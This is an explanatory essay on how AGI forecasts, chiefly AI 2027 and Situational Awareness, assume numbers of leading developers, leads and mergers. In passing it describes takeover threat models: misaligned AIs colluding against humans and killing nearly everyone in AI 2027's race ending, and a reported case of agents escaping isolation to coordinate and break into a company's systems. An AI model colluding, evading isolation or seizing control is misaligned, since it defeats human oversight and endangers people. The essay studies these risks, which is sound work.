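# How many leading AI developers do AGI scenarios and forecasts assume?

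## What a scenario assumes about the number of leading developers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at the level of skilled humans. Researchers, forecasters and bloggers have published many accounts of how it might arrive. Some are month-by-month stories in which a company keeps improving its systems until they outperform people at almost everything. Others assign probabilities to questions such as which company will get there first. They define AGI differently, sometimes very differently, but they all assume something about who is competing to build it, for example that one company is well ahead, that half a dozen are close together, or that two governments are competing and everyone else works for them. Most writers concentrate on dates and dangers and give this assumption a sentence or two, though much of what happens next in their accounts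 depends on it.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

A frontier developer is a company or state project that can train models at or near the best capability in existence. The research group Epoch AI uses nearly the same definition in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). In principle, it counts the developers with the most computing power, plus those with less that still compete globally on capability, such as the leading Chinese ones. The number of frontier developers depends on which measure is used. Epoch's top five by computing power for 2025 and 2026 are all American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI), but a count based on capability also includes some Chinese companies.

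Few organisations qualify, mostly because of money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Staying at the frontier costs far more, because developers also pay for the many experiments and unreleased models that precede the final training run (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre needs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid raising that sum themselves by renting most of their chips, but Anthropic still spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Researchers are the other scarce input. For the models that *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) covers in depth, research staff accounted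 for 29 to 49 per cent of development cost, including equity. When Meta turned to frontier AI in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg personally courted top researchers with enormous pay packages, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

### Count, leads and mergers

A concentration assumption is what a scenario or forecast supposes about the frontier developers as a group. It has three parts.

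- The count of frontier developers. Example: *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for a joint project of the United States and its allies, starts from "perhaps four projects".
- The leads between them. The leading developer is the one whose best model, released or not, is ahead of all others. Every other frontier developer is a follower, and a lead is the calendar time a follower needs to reach the leading developer's present capability. Example: in *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, a month-by-month scenario, the other companies are 3 to 9 months behind.
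- Whether they merge. A merger of projects joins several developers' staff and computing power into one project, by agreement or by government order. Example: the allied project just mentioned would, in its last phase, fold in the private companies and leave perhaps one project out of the four.

The number of leading developers and the gaps between them can vary separately, so the count alone is not very informative. For example, a field of ten frontier developers looks a lot like a monopoly if one of them is two years ahead, but a field of two developers a week apart does not.

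### Why the count is hard to read off a text

A scenario may name only one company because one is easier to follow. *AI 2027* centres on a fictional company, OpenBrain, which Kokotajlo and colleagues invented "to avoid singling out any one existing company", so the single name doesn't show how many companies they expected at the front. When a scenario refers to rivals only as "the others", there could be two of them or eight, and the difference matters once a character proposes that everyone slow down together.

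Some scenarios treat a whole country as a single actor. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* as a contest in which the US government "wakes up", China steals the leading American model, and an arms race between the two follows. A reader with only the summary would count two actors. The full story has several American companies, and the Chinese side becomes one project only because its government pushes researchers from different companies into a collective. The single Chinese actor is therefore a prediction about a merger. In other scenarios, "China" or "the US" may be only shorthand for several companies, and readers can tell the difference only if the writer describes how the companies came to act as one.

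A fairly good check is whether a follower ever does something that the leading developer has to respond to. If not, the scenario effectively assumes one leading developer, however many rivals it lists.

### Released models and models kept in-house

Outsiders see the models that companies release, but a company's best model may be unreleased. Its lead in released models can therefore differ from its in-house lead. Suppose company A finishes a model in August and releases it the following January, and company B finishes an equally good one that July and releases it immediately. Judging by release dates, A leads by six months, but its in-house lead is eleven months. If A instead releases its model immediately and B delays releasing a finished one, release dates overstate A's in-house lead.

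Companies have good reasons to use a new model internally before releasing it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps its second-generation system, Agent-2, from the public partly because it is dangerous and partly to use it for research. Real companies have moved in this direction. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that companies now acknowledge their internal AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) as the real frontier of capability. Anthropic put the number of agents doing research and engineering there at about 30,000 at any one time in August 2026. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that companies could automate much of their research without anyone outside noticing, and that current reporting rules do not cover this well.

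A published lead is also always a little out of date, because analysts can measure how long a follower takes only after it has caught up. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives a typical figure from October 2026. On tests of cyber skill, the best model with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. This figure compares released models. Using it for a scenario about what happens inside the companies also requires assuming how long each one holds its models back, and few outsiders have data on that.

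### Intelligence explosion, misalignment and takeover

Much of the writing about AGI focuses on AI systems doing AI research. The usual measure of their effect is the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster a developer's algorithms improve with AI assistance than without it. As Kokotajlo and colleagues define it, a multiplier of 1.5 means that one week of research yields what would otherwise take a week and a half. The multiplier excludes gains from buying more hardware, and Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of current progress to algorithms. If the gains from algorithms and hardware add together, a multiplier of 3 doubles the overall pace.

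An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI systems doing AI research. I. J. Good introduced the idea in the 1960s. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems. Each discovery tends to be harder than the one before, so the loop speeds up only if the workforce grows fast enough to make up for this. Chan and colleagues measure this balance with r, the returns to research effort once AI does all the research. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. The central estimates they cite range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

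An intelligence explosion could be slowed or prevented because experiments need computing power, training runs take months, and some tasks may resist automation. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and in places mixed. The 25 researchers from frontier companies and universities interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether one will happen. An explosion could affect the number of leading developers by widening the gap between the first and the rest. At today's pace, a three-month lead amounts to three months of progress. If the leading developer alone were going ten times faster, the same lead would amount to two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

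A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its developers intended. Developers cannot write goals directly into a model. They train it on examples and feedback, so it may behave well in tests and still have other goals. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. Policy documents more often use the term "loss of control". According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), people who use that term mostly mean takeover by capable, misaligned AIs, though humans could also lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts consider such outcomes implausible, while others take even human extinction seriously.

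One worry about an intelligence explosion is what Pistillo and colleagues call a misalignment cycle. If misaligned agents do AI research, they could pass their misalignment on to successors, each more capable than the last.

### Why the number matters

Suppose the leading developer finds signs that its newest system is misaligned and wants three months to investigate. It can stop and still be first if it has a nine-month lead, but with a three-week lead it gives up first place unless the followers stop too. Each additional developer is one more that has to agree to stop. Pistillo and colleagues similarly argue that the more of the research AI agents do, the more a developer loses by keeping humans in the process, and that it loses most when companies expect an early lead to become permanent. They quote companies predicting that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI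 itself".

The number of leading developers also affects who ends up in power if the technology works as intended. Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power, whether between states, companies or branches of government, hold only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. This counts against a long lead, because a lead long enough for a developer to pause without giving up much may also be long enough that no outsider can make it pause. In his summary of *AI 2027*, Alexander expects that if the AI turns out aligned, power will settle on a double-digit number of technology magnates and members of the US executive branch, a group "too divided to be crushingly dictatorial". The outcome would be different if a single person held that power.

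Scenarios also differ in whether people must deal with one AI or several. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes loss-of-control scenarios that range from a single system to many. The number of AIs can differ from the number of developers. Chan and colleagues recount an incident from July 2026 in which roughly 1,200 agents from one developer, OpenAI, each supposed to work in isolation, coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that agents built on the same underlying model may fail in the same way at the same time. A thousand copies from one company could therefore amount to a single AI in that respect. Systems from four companies would come from four separate training efforts, though whether that makes them safer is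 disputed.

### How well a writer defends the assumption, and what depends on it

Concentration assumptions differ in how much support their writers give them. Four steps cover most cases.

1. Adopted for convenience: the writer needed some number, picked a simple one and perhaps admitted it. The invented name OpenBrain is a convenience of this kind.
2. Asserted: the writer states that, say, two companies will stay in front, as a claim about the world, and gives no reason.
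3. Argued for: the writer gives reasons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* has an example, namely that if clusters and models come to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, this alone will leave frontier training in a tiny number of hands.
4. Modelled with numbers: the writer derives the assumption from stated quantities, so that a reader can change one and recompute.

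Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* comes close to the fourth step. In what Epoch calls a naive illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the world's AI-relevant compute, the hardware suited to training and running advanced AI. Their compute grows a third faster than the world total each year, so their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. Shares of hardware do not translate directly into a number of frontier developers, but readers can substitute their own growth gap. At 10 per cent instead of 33, the share after five years would be nearer a third.

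Readers can check more at a higher step, but a higher step does not make the number more likely to be true. A bare assertion by someone who knows the companies well may be more accurate than a model with poor inputs. Different parts of one text can also be on different steps. For example, a text may contain a careful argument for the leads but nothing about mergers.

A reader can also test how sensitive a scenario is to this assumption by changing it, holding the rest fixed, and seeing which conclusions still hold. For example, a scenario might have one company lead by nine months, automate its research, end up with a misaligned system and lose control of it. If the lead were two weeks instead, the system would still be misaligned, because the misalignment came from the way developers train models. But the company could no longer take the three-month pause it considers without losing its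 lead. The ending in which a single AI faces no rival would probably change too, since another company would have a comparable system within the month.

Raising the number of developers from one to four while holding the rest of a scenario fixed requires a choice about compute. If the world's AI-relevant compute stays fixed, each developer gets a quarter of what the single one had, and AGI probably comes later. If compute per developer stays fixed, the date can stay the same, but the scenario needs four times as many chips.

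## AI 2027: one leading company, trailing American rivals and one Chinese project

*AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, is a scenario that starts in mid-2025 and splits into two endings in October 2027. Misaligned AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 in the race ending, while people stay in charge in the slowdown ending. The scenario gives dates and figures for almost every step, including how far the other companies trail the leader, so its assumption about the concentration of AI development is easier to identify than most.

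### How the scenario came about

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author and a former OpenAI researcher, published a rougher scenario of the same kind in 2021. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. They started from the present, wrote the first few months, and kept working out what would happen next until they reached an ending. They discarded the draft and started again many times. Scott Alexander rewrote their material to make it more readable.

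The group also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a situation in assigned roles. More than 100 people commented on drafts of *AI 2027*, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical AI work. Tabletop exercises can include only a limited number of participants, which may favour a story with few actors.

The AI 2027 team first wrote the race ending, which seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the slowdown ending to also show a hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, and they warn that it is not a recommendation. The American companies merge only in the slowdown ending, so they remain separate in the ending the team found most plausible.

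### A lead of 3 to 9 months over the other companies

AI 2027 centres on an invented company, OpenBrain, which is building the world's largest data centres in late 2025. It has computing power equal to 2.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and has spent $100 billion on it. AI 2027 puts the other companies 3 to 9 months behind, in a parenthesis that begins "We imagine", and gives no reason for the estimate. A three-month pause would erase OpenBrain's lead at the low end of that range but leave it six months ahead at the high end.

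After that, the scenario mentions the American rivals about every six months. Early in 2026, several competing public models match Agent-0, OpenBrain's best public model, and one of them has open weights. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1, which it finished training in late 2025. Late in 2026 the others seem to be catching up again, and OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini, which is ten times cheaper. In July 2027 the trailing American companies release systems that come close to the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. They also press the government for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but by then OpenBrain has the President's support. It announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of the system it has kept in-house since March.

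The American rivals prompt OpenBrain to release products but don't change its research. Each time, it releases something it already had or a cheap version of it.

The July episode also allows a second estimate of the lead. Companies that reach January's level in July are about six months behind, or perhaps four or five if they used the new system in-house before releasing it. That is near the middle of the original range, so the lead over American rivals has hardly changed in a year and a half. Over the same period, OpenBrain's AI R&D progress multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027 and 10 in June. To stay six months behind, a follower must go through the same acceleration half a year later. AI 2027 gives no multiplier for any American rival, so it's hard to tell whether Kokotajlo and colleagues intended this.

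OpenBrain is the leading developer at the start of AI 2027 and stays ahead until the endings, although its lead could be as short as three months and several well-funded companies are trying to pass it. Who leads is therefore a separate assumption from the size of the lead, and the scenario does not discuss it.

### DeepCent, before and after the theft

DeepCent, the fictional leading Chinese company, stands in for DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others, which Kokotajlo and colleagues believe all have strong AGI projects. In mid-2026 it is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models. AI 2027 bases this gap on DeepSeek's R1, which was released in January 2025 and was competitive with OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024. The releases were only a month apart, but OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months, so it presumably had something about as good as R1 a few months before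 o1's launch.

This argument applies the distinction between released and in-house leads to a real pair of models, and it is a decent reason to think the gap was more than a month. A six-month gap needs a further explanation, and AI 2027 offers chips as that explanation. Export controls leave China with about 12 per cent of the world's AI-relevant compute in mid-2026, much of it older hardware that is harder to use.

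In February 2027 Chinese intelligence steals the weights of Agent-2, which at that point triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. By August DeepCent is two months behind, with a research multiplier of 10 against OpenBrain's 25. The two-month gap fits the other numbers fairly well, since OpenBrain's own multiplier was 10 in June and AI 2027 describes DeepCent as working at half OpenBrain's pace. If DeepCent drew level in February and then did half as much research as OpenBrain, by mid-August it would be where OpenBrain was in late June, a little under two months earlier. At a constant research speed, the same half pace would have left it more than three months behind. The gap is shorter because OpenBrain sped up and did most of its research in the last few weeks.

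| Date | OpenBrain's best system | Trailing American companies | DeepCent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Agent-1 | 3–9 months behind | no separate figure |
| Mid-2026 | improved Agent-1 | no figure | about 6 months behind |
| July 2027 | Agent-3 | about 6 months behind | no figure |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, multiplier 25 | no figure | 2 months behind, multiplier 10 |
| September–October 2027 | Agent-4, multiplier about 50 | no figure | 2 months behind |
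| November 2027, race ending | Agent-5 | no figure | 3 months behind |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | Safer-1 | merged into OpenBrain | about level |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | Safer-3, multiplier 200 | merged into OpenBrain | close behind, multiplier 150 |

Before the theft, DeepCent and a typical American follower are both about half a year behind the leader. Afterwards, DeepCent is clearly second, while the American followers are still about half a year behind. The theft largely explains why the scenario is a race between one American company and one Chinese one.

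Oddly, only China gains from OpenBrain's poor security. In May 2027 OpenBrain's employees still go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies, and many of its algorithmic secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. The scenario treats this as a way for secrets to reach China. They would seem at least as likely to reach American competitors, yet no American company closes the gap this way.

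### Shares of the world's compute

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has 20 per cent of the world's AI-relevant compute in August 2027, all American companies together have 70 per cent, and China has 10 per cent. That leaves 50 per cent for the other American companies, two and a half times OpenBrain's share, and 20 per cent for the rest of the world. OpenBrain's share is roughly the same as a year earlier. In the scenario's 2026 figures, the world's active AI compute costs $1 trillion and draws 38 gigawatts, of which OpenBrain accounts for $200 billion and 6 gigawatts.

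Twenty of the 70 points in the American total would be of no use to a rival AGI project, because they consist of small clusters, critical applications and hardware that would be hard to secure. The other 50 are OpenBrain's 20 and 30 from the five largest trailing American projects, which merge with it in the slowdown ending. Those five projects have an average of six points each, or slightly more if they keep some back.

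DeepCent uses about 75 per cent of China's compute, with about 60 per cent at its main site and 15 per cent elsewhere. China has 10 per cent of the world's compute, so DeepCent has about 7.5 per cent. An average trailing American company therefore has almost as much hardware as the entire Chinese national project, and the American hardware is better and easier to use.

The story follows DeepCent closely and mostly loses sight of the trailing American companies. Part of the reason is the theft, and another part is that the US government has legal power over American companies. Compute can't be the reason. The government can slow American companies down, buy them out or take their data centres, while its only options with DeepCent are sabotage, war or a treaty. Kokotajlo and colleagues list help with slowing competitors among OpenBrain's reasons for staying on good terms with the White House.

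### The merger in China

In mid-2026 the General Secretary, who had been suspicious of software companies, commits to a national AI effort and begins to nationalise Chinese AI research. At first the companies share only ideas, because they are busy finishing work already under way. By the end of the year they share model weights and split tasks across their data centres. Over a year the best researchers move into a collective led by DeepCent, with a new, very large data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

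In the scenario, the collective begins with almost half of China's AI-relevant compute and over 80 per cent of new chips. Some compute stays outside it because internet companies need hardware for things like recommendation algorithms, much of the rest is in small scattered clusters, and some companies had already ordered chips for other purposes. By August 2027 the collective has 75 per cent of China's AI-relevant compute. China's share of the world total falls from 12 to 10 per cent over the same period, but the share that DeepCent can use grows from roughly 6 to 7.5 per cent.

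In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government pools its companies' work because they cannot match OpenBrain separately, and pooling is the one advantage available to a country with a seventh of America's compute. This is plausible, but *AI 2027* gives little explanation of why the government would act in mid-2026 in particular, or why the companies would go along so smoothly.

### The merger in the United States

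American officials first consider a merger in August 2027, as a contingency plan in case the country's lead is threatened. The government would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, to take trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain. It carries out the plan only in the scenario's slowdown branch.

The scenario splits into two endings in October, when OpenBrain's safety researchers have signs that Agent-4 is misaligned and want to stop using it. A committee of company managers and government officials votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending, and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain then gathers enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, whose reasoning humans can read. Safer-1 speeds up research by a factor of only 20, compared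 with 70 for Agent-4, so the slowdown uses up OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent.

The President responds by negotiating with the heads of the other American AGI companies. They want to keep their power, and they trust OpenBrain's safety record less than OpenBrain does. They agree to a soft nationalisation in return for concessions, mainly a place in the project. The government then uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI work of the top five trailing companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's compute rises from 20 to 50 per cent, and many of the other companies' staff join it.

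Kokotajlo and colleagues call forcing the merger on unwilling chief executives a potential "political and legal nightmare", so in their scenario the executives are bought off. They don't sue, and they accept token payments for their hardware. It is doubtful that five companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars would agree to this within a few weeks, but the scenario at least gives a reason why they do.

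Several features of the good outcome depend on this merger. OpenBrain and DeepCent are about level in December 2027, and OpenBrain pulls ahead again because it has five times as much compute. Without the merger it would have had twice as much. The merger also changes who controls the technology. The committee now includes five to ten technology executives, some from the former rivals, and five to ten government officials, including the President. Its members can read each other's conversations with the AI, a check that a single company's management would not have had. Outside alignment researchers also join, several dozen in October and hundreds by January, and they include people who disagree with OpenBrain's way of doing things. They could have joined without a merger, but this would have been harder to arrange while their employers were still competing with OpenBrain.

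### Seven developers, of which two affect the outcome

AI 2027 gives no total number of developers, so the count has to be pieced together from these details. At the start there are OpenBrain, at least five other American companies and at least three Chinese ones. After the Chinese merger there are about seven developers: OpenBrain, the five trailing American projects and the DeepCent collective. After the American merger there are two. Russia has no significant AGI project, and a European call for an independent effort does not produce one. The number of trailing American projects appears only in the slowdown ending.

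Seven is also a generous count if a frontier developer must be at or near the best existing capability. A company six months behind in July 2027 has a system about as capable as the one OpenBrain had in January, and since then OpenBrain has automated coding and begun to automate the rest of its research.

In the October debate, the people who want to keep using Agent-4 argue that the evidence against it is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind, so a slowdown would sacrifice America's lead. Nobody in the debate worries about the other American companies catching up. This makes sense because the government is involved and could order them to stop too. It can't order DeepCent to stop, and its alternatives are strikes on Chinese data centres or a last-minute treaty. In this scenario, then, whether OpenBrain can pause depends much more on the one foreign developer than on the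 number of American ones.

The race ending drops the American rivals completely. In November China, now three months behind, offers major concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause, but OpenBrain's leaders see no reason to stop while they are winning. By early 2028 the Chinese system, DeepCent-2, is mildly superhuman and misaligned. DeepCent-2 and OpenBrain's Agent-5 agree to support each other's interests against humans. They push both countries into an arms build-up, then present a peace deal in which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Consensus-1, which has no rival, kills nearly everyone.

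AI 2027 doesn't explain what happens to the five trailing American companies in this ending. Nobody uses the Defense Production Act, so they should still have their staff and 30 per cent of the world's compute. If they stayed six months behind, they would have systems like Agent-4 around March 2028 and like Agent-5 around May, long before the deal of 2029. These systems would presumably be misaligned too, since the companies train them in similar ways, and the agreement between two AIs would have had to include seven. Perhaps Agent-5, which by then advises most senior officials, would have had the others stopped. That would fit the plot, but the story doesn't include it. The ending with a single AI and no rival therefore depends on this omission as well as on the stated leads.

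### How well each part is defended

On the four-step scale, from convenience to a model with numbers, the parts come out quite differently.

- **OpenBrain as the only named American company: convenience,** as already noted.
- **The lead of 3 to 9 months, and the fact that nobody overtakes OpenBrain: asserted.** The lead is a figure without a reason. The unchanging leader isn't even stated as a claim.
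- **DeepCent's six months: argued for,** though from one pair of models.
- **DeepCent's two months after the theft: close to modelled.** The pace, the multipliers and the date of the theft are all there, and a reader can vary them. Whether the theft would succeed is a separate question, and a two-actor race depends on it.
- **Compute shares: modelled.** China's total of 3 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, for example, is the 1.5 million of a year earlier plus about 450,000 smuggled, 800,000 made by Huawei and 250,000 legally imported. Someone who thinks Huawei will make twice as many can redo the sum.
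- **The Chinese merger: asserted as an event, with its effects in numbers.**
- **The American merger: argued for,** with an admission that it would fail if the executives resisted.

*AI 2027* covers hardware and China most carefully and the other American companies least carefully. The forecasts behind its dates have the same emphasis. The timelines forecast estimates when OpenBrain will have an in-house superhuman coder, an AI that does any coding task as well as a leading AI company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. The takeoff forecast estimates how quickly AI improves from there. For each milestone, it estimates how long humans alone would take to reach the next one, then shortens that time according to how much AI speeds up the work. As *AI 2027* summarises them, neither of these forecasts includes competitors. The compute forecast divides the world's chips among companies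 and countries, so it includes rivals as owners of hardware.

Adding or removing American followers would therefore not change the date of the superhuman coder, as long as OpenBrain kept its 20 per cent. Competition might change that date by making OpenBrain spend more on products and less on research, or take more risks. The story describes some of this pressure, but the milestone calculation doesn't include it.

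The group later added notes about dates to the web version of *AI 2027*. In July 2025 they made their median for the superhuman coder about a year and a half later, while keeping 2027 as a serious possibility. In November they added that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians had been somewhat later. In December they corrected a graph. The notes don't cover the number of companies or the leads, but a delay matters for both. If the coder arrives in 2029 rather than 2027, an unexplained lead of 3 to 9 months has to last two years longer, and the trailing companies have two more years to catch up, run out of money or merge.

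### The complaint that the rivals barely appear

Some readers object that AI 2027 almost leaves out OpenBrain's American competitors. OpenBrain appears on nearly every page and DeepCent is the recurring threat, but no other American company has a name, a strategy or a described system. Real American companies compete with each other for investors, employees and government contracts, and the scenario includes very little of this.

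A harsher version of the complaint is that the omission suits a company like OpenAI. A firm raising money would like investors to believe that it is several months ahead, that its only serious competitor is Chinese, and that the government might some day give it everyone else's hardware. It would also like its lead to be in unreleased systems, because outsiders couldn't disprove it. Deliberate flattery is unlikely, since Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety concerns. The complaint is that, after years there, he would see the field from inside one company and find this picture natural.

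Defenders of AI 2027 reply that it does include American rivals, but their models are less capable, so AI speeds up their research less and they matter less with each month of the intelligence explosion. They also argue that the story would work just as well if another company replaced OpenBrain. Finally, they point out that the slowdown ending brings the rivals into the project, and could have done so as a merger of equals.

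The first reply is the most important, and it is about half right. It explains why a company with January's technology has little influence on the research frontier in October, but a company can matter in other ways. The five chief executives distrust OpenBrain's safety record, and their companies have the expertise to assess the evidence about Agent-4. Once that evidence had leaked to the *New York Times* in October, they would have had good reason to voice their distrust publicly. It comes up only in November of the slowdown ending, when it makes them harder to bargain with. The reply also fits badly with DeepCent's role. DeepCent's AI speeds up research by a factor of 10, against 25 for OpenBrain's, yet DeepCent still determines what OpenBrain feels able to do.

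The claim that any company could fill OpenBrain's place is true of the number of developers and the size of their leads, but less true of the plot. A leader with Google's cash would have had less need to sell Agent-3-mini to the public in July 2027, and without that release the trailing companies and voters would have known much less about how far ahead the leader was.

The ending that Kokotajlo and colleagues found most plausible is evidence against the idea that AI 2027 is a sales pitch, since OpenBrain's victory over its rivals leads to human extinction. The objection about the missing rivals holds whatever the motive. The scenario is detailed enough that it could have included a paragraph on what the second-placed American company was doing in October 2027, and that company's behaviour could have changed the vote.

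## Situational Awareness: American labs merged into one government project

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with several competing American labs and forecasts that they will most likely merge into a single national project by 2027 or 2028. In *AI 2027*, published ten months later, the American companies merge in only one of the two endings.

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024, and he published the series *Situational Awareness* that June. He says it draws on public information, his own ideas and San Francisco gossip. By AGI he means models as capable as experts that can work alongside people as colleagues. He finds it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models will do the work of an AI researcher.

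He gets this date by extending trends. The computing power of the largest training runs and the efficiency of algorithms each grow roughly threefold a year, and developers keep removing limitations, such as a chatbot's inability to use a computer. Once AI systems can do AI research, he expects hundreds of millions of copies to make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year, leading to superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) by about 2030.

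### Clusters, secrets and the two or three leaders

The largest training cluster of 2022 had the equivalent of about 10,000 H100 chips and cost about $500 million. If the trend continues, the largest cluster would have the equivalent of 1 million H100s in about 2026, 10 million in 2028 and 100 million in 2030. The 2030 cluster would cost over a trillion dollars and use more than a fifth of America's current electricity production. Aschenbrenner suggests that building it may take a national consortium.

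The trillion-dollar cluster doesn't fit Aschenbrenner's own dates as an argument for a single project, because it comes two years or more after he expects the labs to have merged. He thinks a cluster costing $100 billion or less will probably be enough for AGI, and he expects the big technology companies to invest many hundreds of billions of dollars each, so several of them could afford to build it.

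His figures also suggest how many competitors there could be. The largest cluster grows about threefold a year and the world's total investment about twofold, so that cluster's share of each year's new chips rises from 1 to 2 per cent in 2024 to about 10 per cent in 2028 and roughly 15 to 30 per cent in 2030. At 10 per cent, several companies could have clusters of that size, even though most chips go to running models rather than training them. At 30 per cent, at most three could. He mentions consolidation to a few leading labs as one reason the share would grow, so his figures partly assume the consolidation and can't be evidence for it.

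His other reason for expecting few leaders is algorithmic secrecy. Labs used to publish their methods, which let newcomers and open-source projects compete. Now the leading labs have stopped publishing, and he expects their approaches to diverge. One frontier lab could get stuck when it runs out of training data, while another finds a way around the problem.

Situational Awareness gives the number of leading developers only in a footnote, which argues against making everything open-source. It says there will be "2-3 or so leading players" because clusters will cost hundreds of billions of dollars and algorithms are now secret. It predicts that open models will lag a couple of years behind and help spread the technology's benefits.

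### Security at the labs

All of this assumes that the labs can keep their secrets, which Aschenbrenner doubts. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he complains that they compare their security with that of "random tech startups" rather than that of defence projects. He thinks Google DeepMind may be the best protected, but it put itself at level 0 on its own scale from 0 to 4. By his reading, a lab would need level 3 to keep out North Korea and level 4 to have a chance against the most capable states.

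He worries about two kinds of theft. Stealing algorithmic secrets would help a rival as much as having a cluster ten or more times larger. Stealing the weights of an automated AI researcher would let a rival start an intelligence explosion from far behind, and *AI 2027* uses this kind of theft to let its Chinese project catch up. If the labs stay private startups, he expects superintelligence to spread to dozens of rogue states. His scenario therefore has a few labs or one project, plus a Chinese competitor, if security is good, but may have dozens of states if it is not.

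Competition makes it hard for a single lab to fix this. Security measures that slow research by 10 per cent would hurt a lab that adopted them alone, but if every American lab adopted them, the country would still be far ahead. This argument only works if the labs are close together, since a lab with a two-year lead could accept the slowdown. A rule that applied to all the labs would solve the problem without a merger.

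Aschenbrenner argues that resisting a determined state takes powers that companies lack, such as vetting employees thoroughly, threatening leakers with prison and defending data centres physically. An unnamed security expert estimated that China could probably still steal the weights after a private crash programme on security, and that only something like a government project could cut the chance of theft below 10%. Even if this single estimate is right, the government could protect three separate companies in the same way.

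### How the state gets involved

The military argument is about decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War as an example. The American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost over 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, because AI systems would do decades of weapons research in that time. In a fast intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months might be enough.

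In the chapter *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that officials in Washington will at first do too little, as they did about Covid in February 2020 and about the atomic bomb in 1939, when the government gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research. He then expects frightening demonstrations, such as AI that helps novices make bioweapons or hacks critical systems on its own, to persuade them that AGI is close. The discovery of Chinese spies in the labs could have the same effect. He expects the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027. The project would be under way between late 2026 and 2028, when a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and Congress would provide trillions of dollars.

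He says little about the merger itself. He expects the labs to "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks), much as they "voluntarily" made safety commitments to the White House in 2023, possibly through a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government. He compares the arrangement to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, but those are separate companies that compete for contracts, so the comparison supports government control better than it supports a merger.

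Situational Awareness also proposes bringing Britain, Japan, South Korea and other allies into the project, on the model of the agreement under which Britain and the United States pooled their nuclear research in the Second World War. It predicts that the merger will be temporary, with the companies returning to private work on civilian uses once the most dangerous period is over.

### Why two years is a healthy lead

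Aschenbrenner considers "say 2 years" a healthy lead for the democratic allies over China. He thinks a two-month lead would leave them no margin for safety. They would race through the intelligence explosion for fear that China might finish first, and they would skip the work needed to keep control of the systems. A lead of one to two years would let them spend an extra six months on alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as intended), build defences against new weapons and give officials time to think.

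A two-year lead would be huge if AI made a decade of progress in one year. The leader could finish its intelligence explosion before the follower started one, and could slow down at the most dangerous point while staying ahead. *Situational Awareness* predicts that the United States will offer China a deal only once the United States is clearly winning. It argues that a treaty between equals would be unstable because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it.

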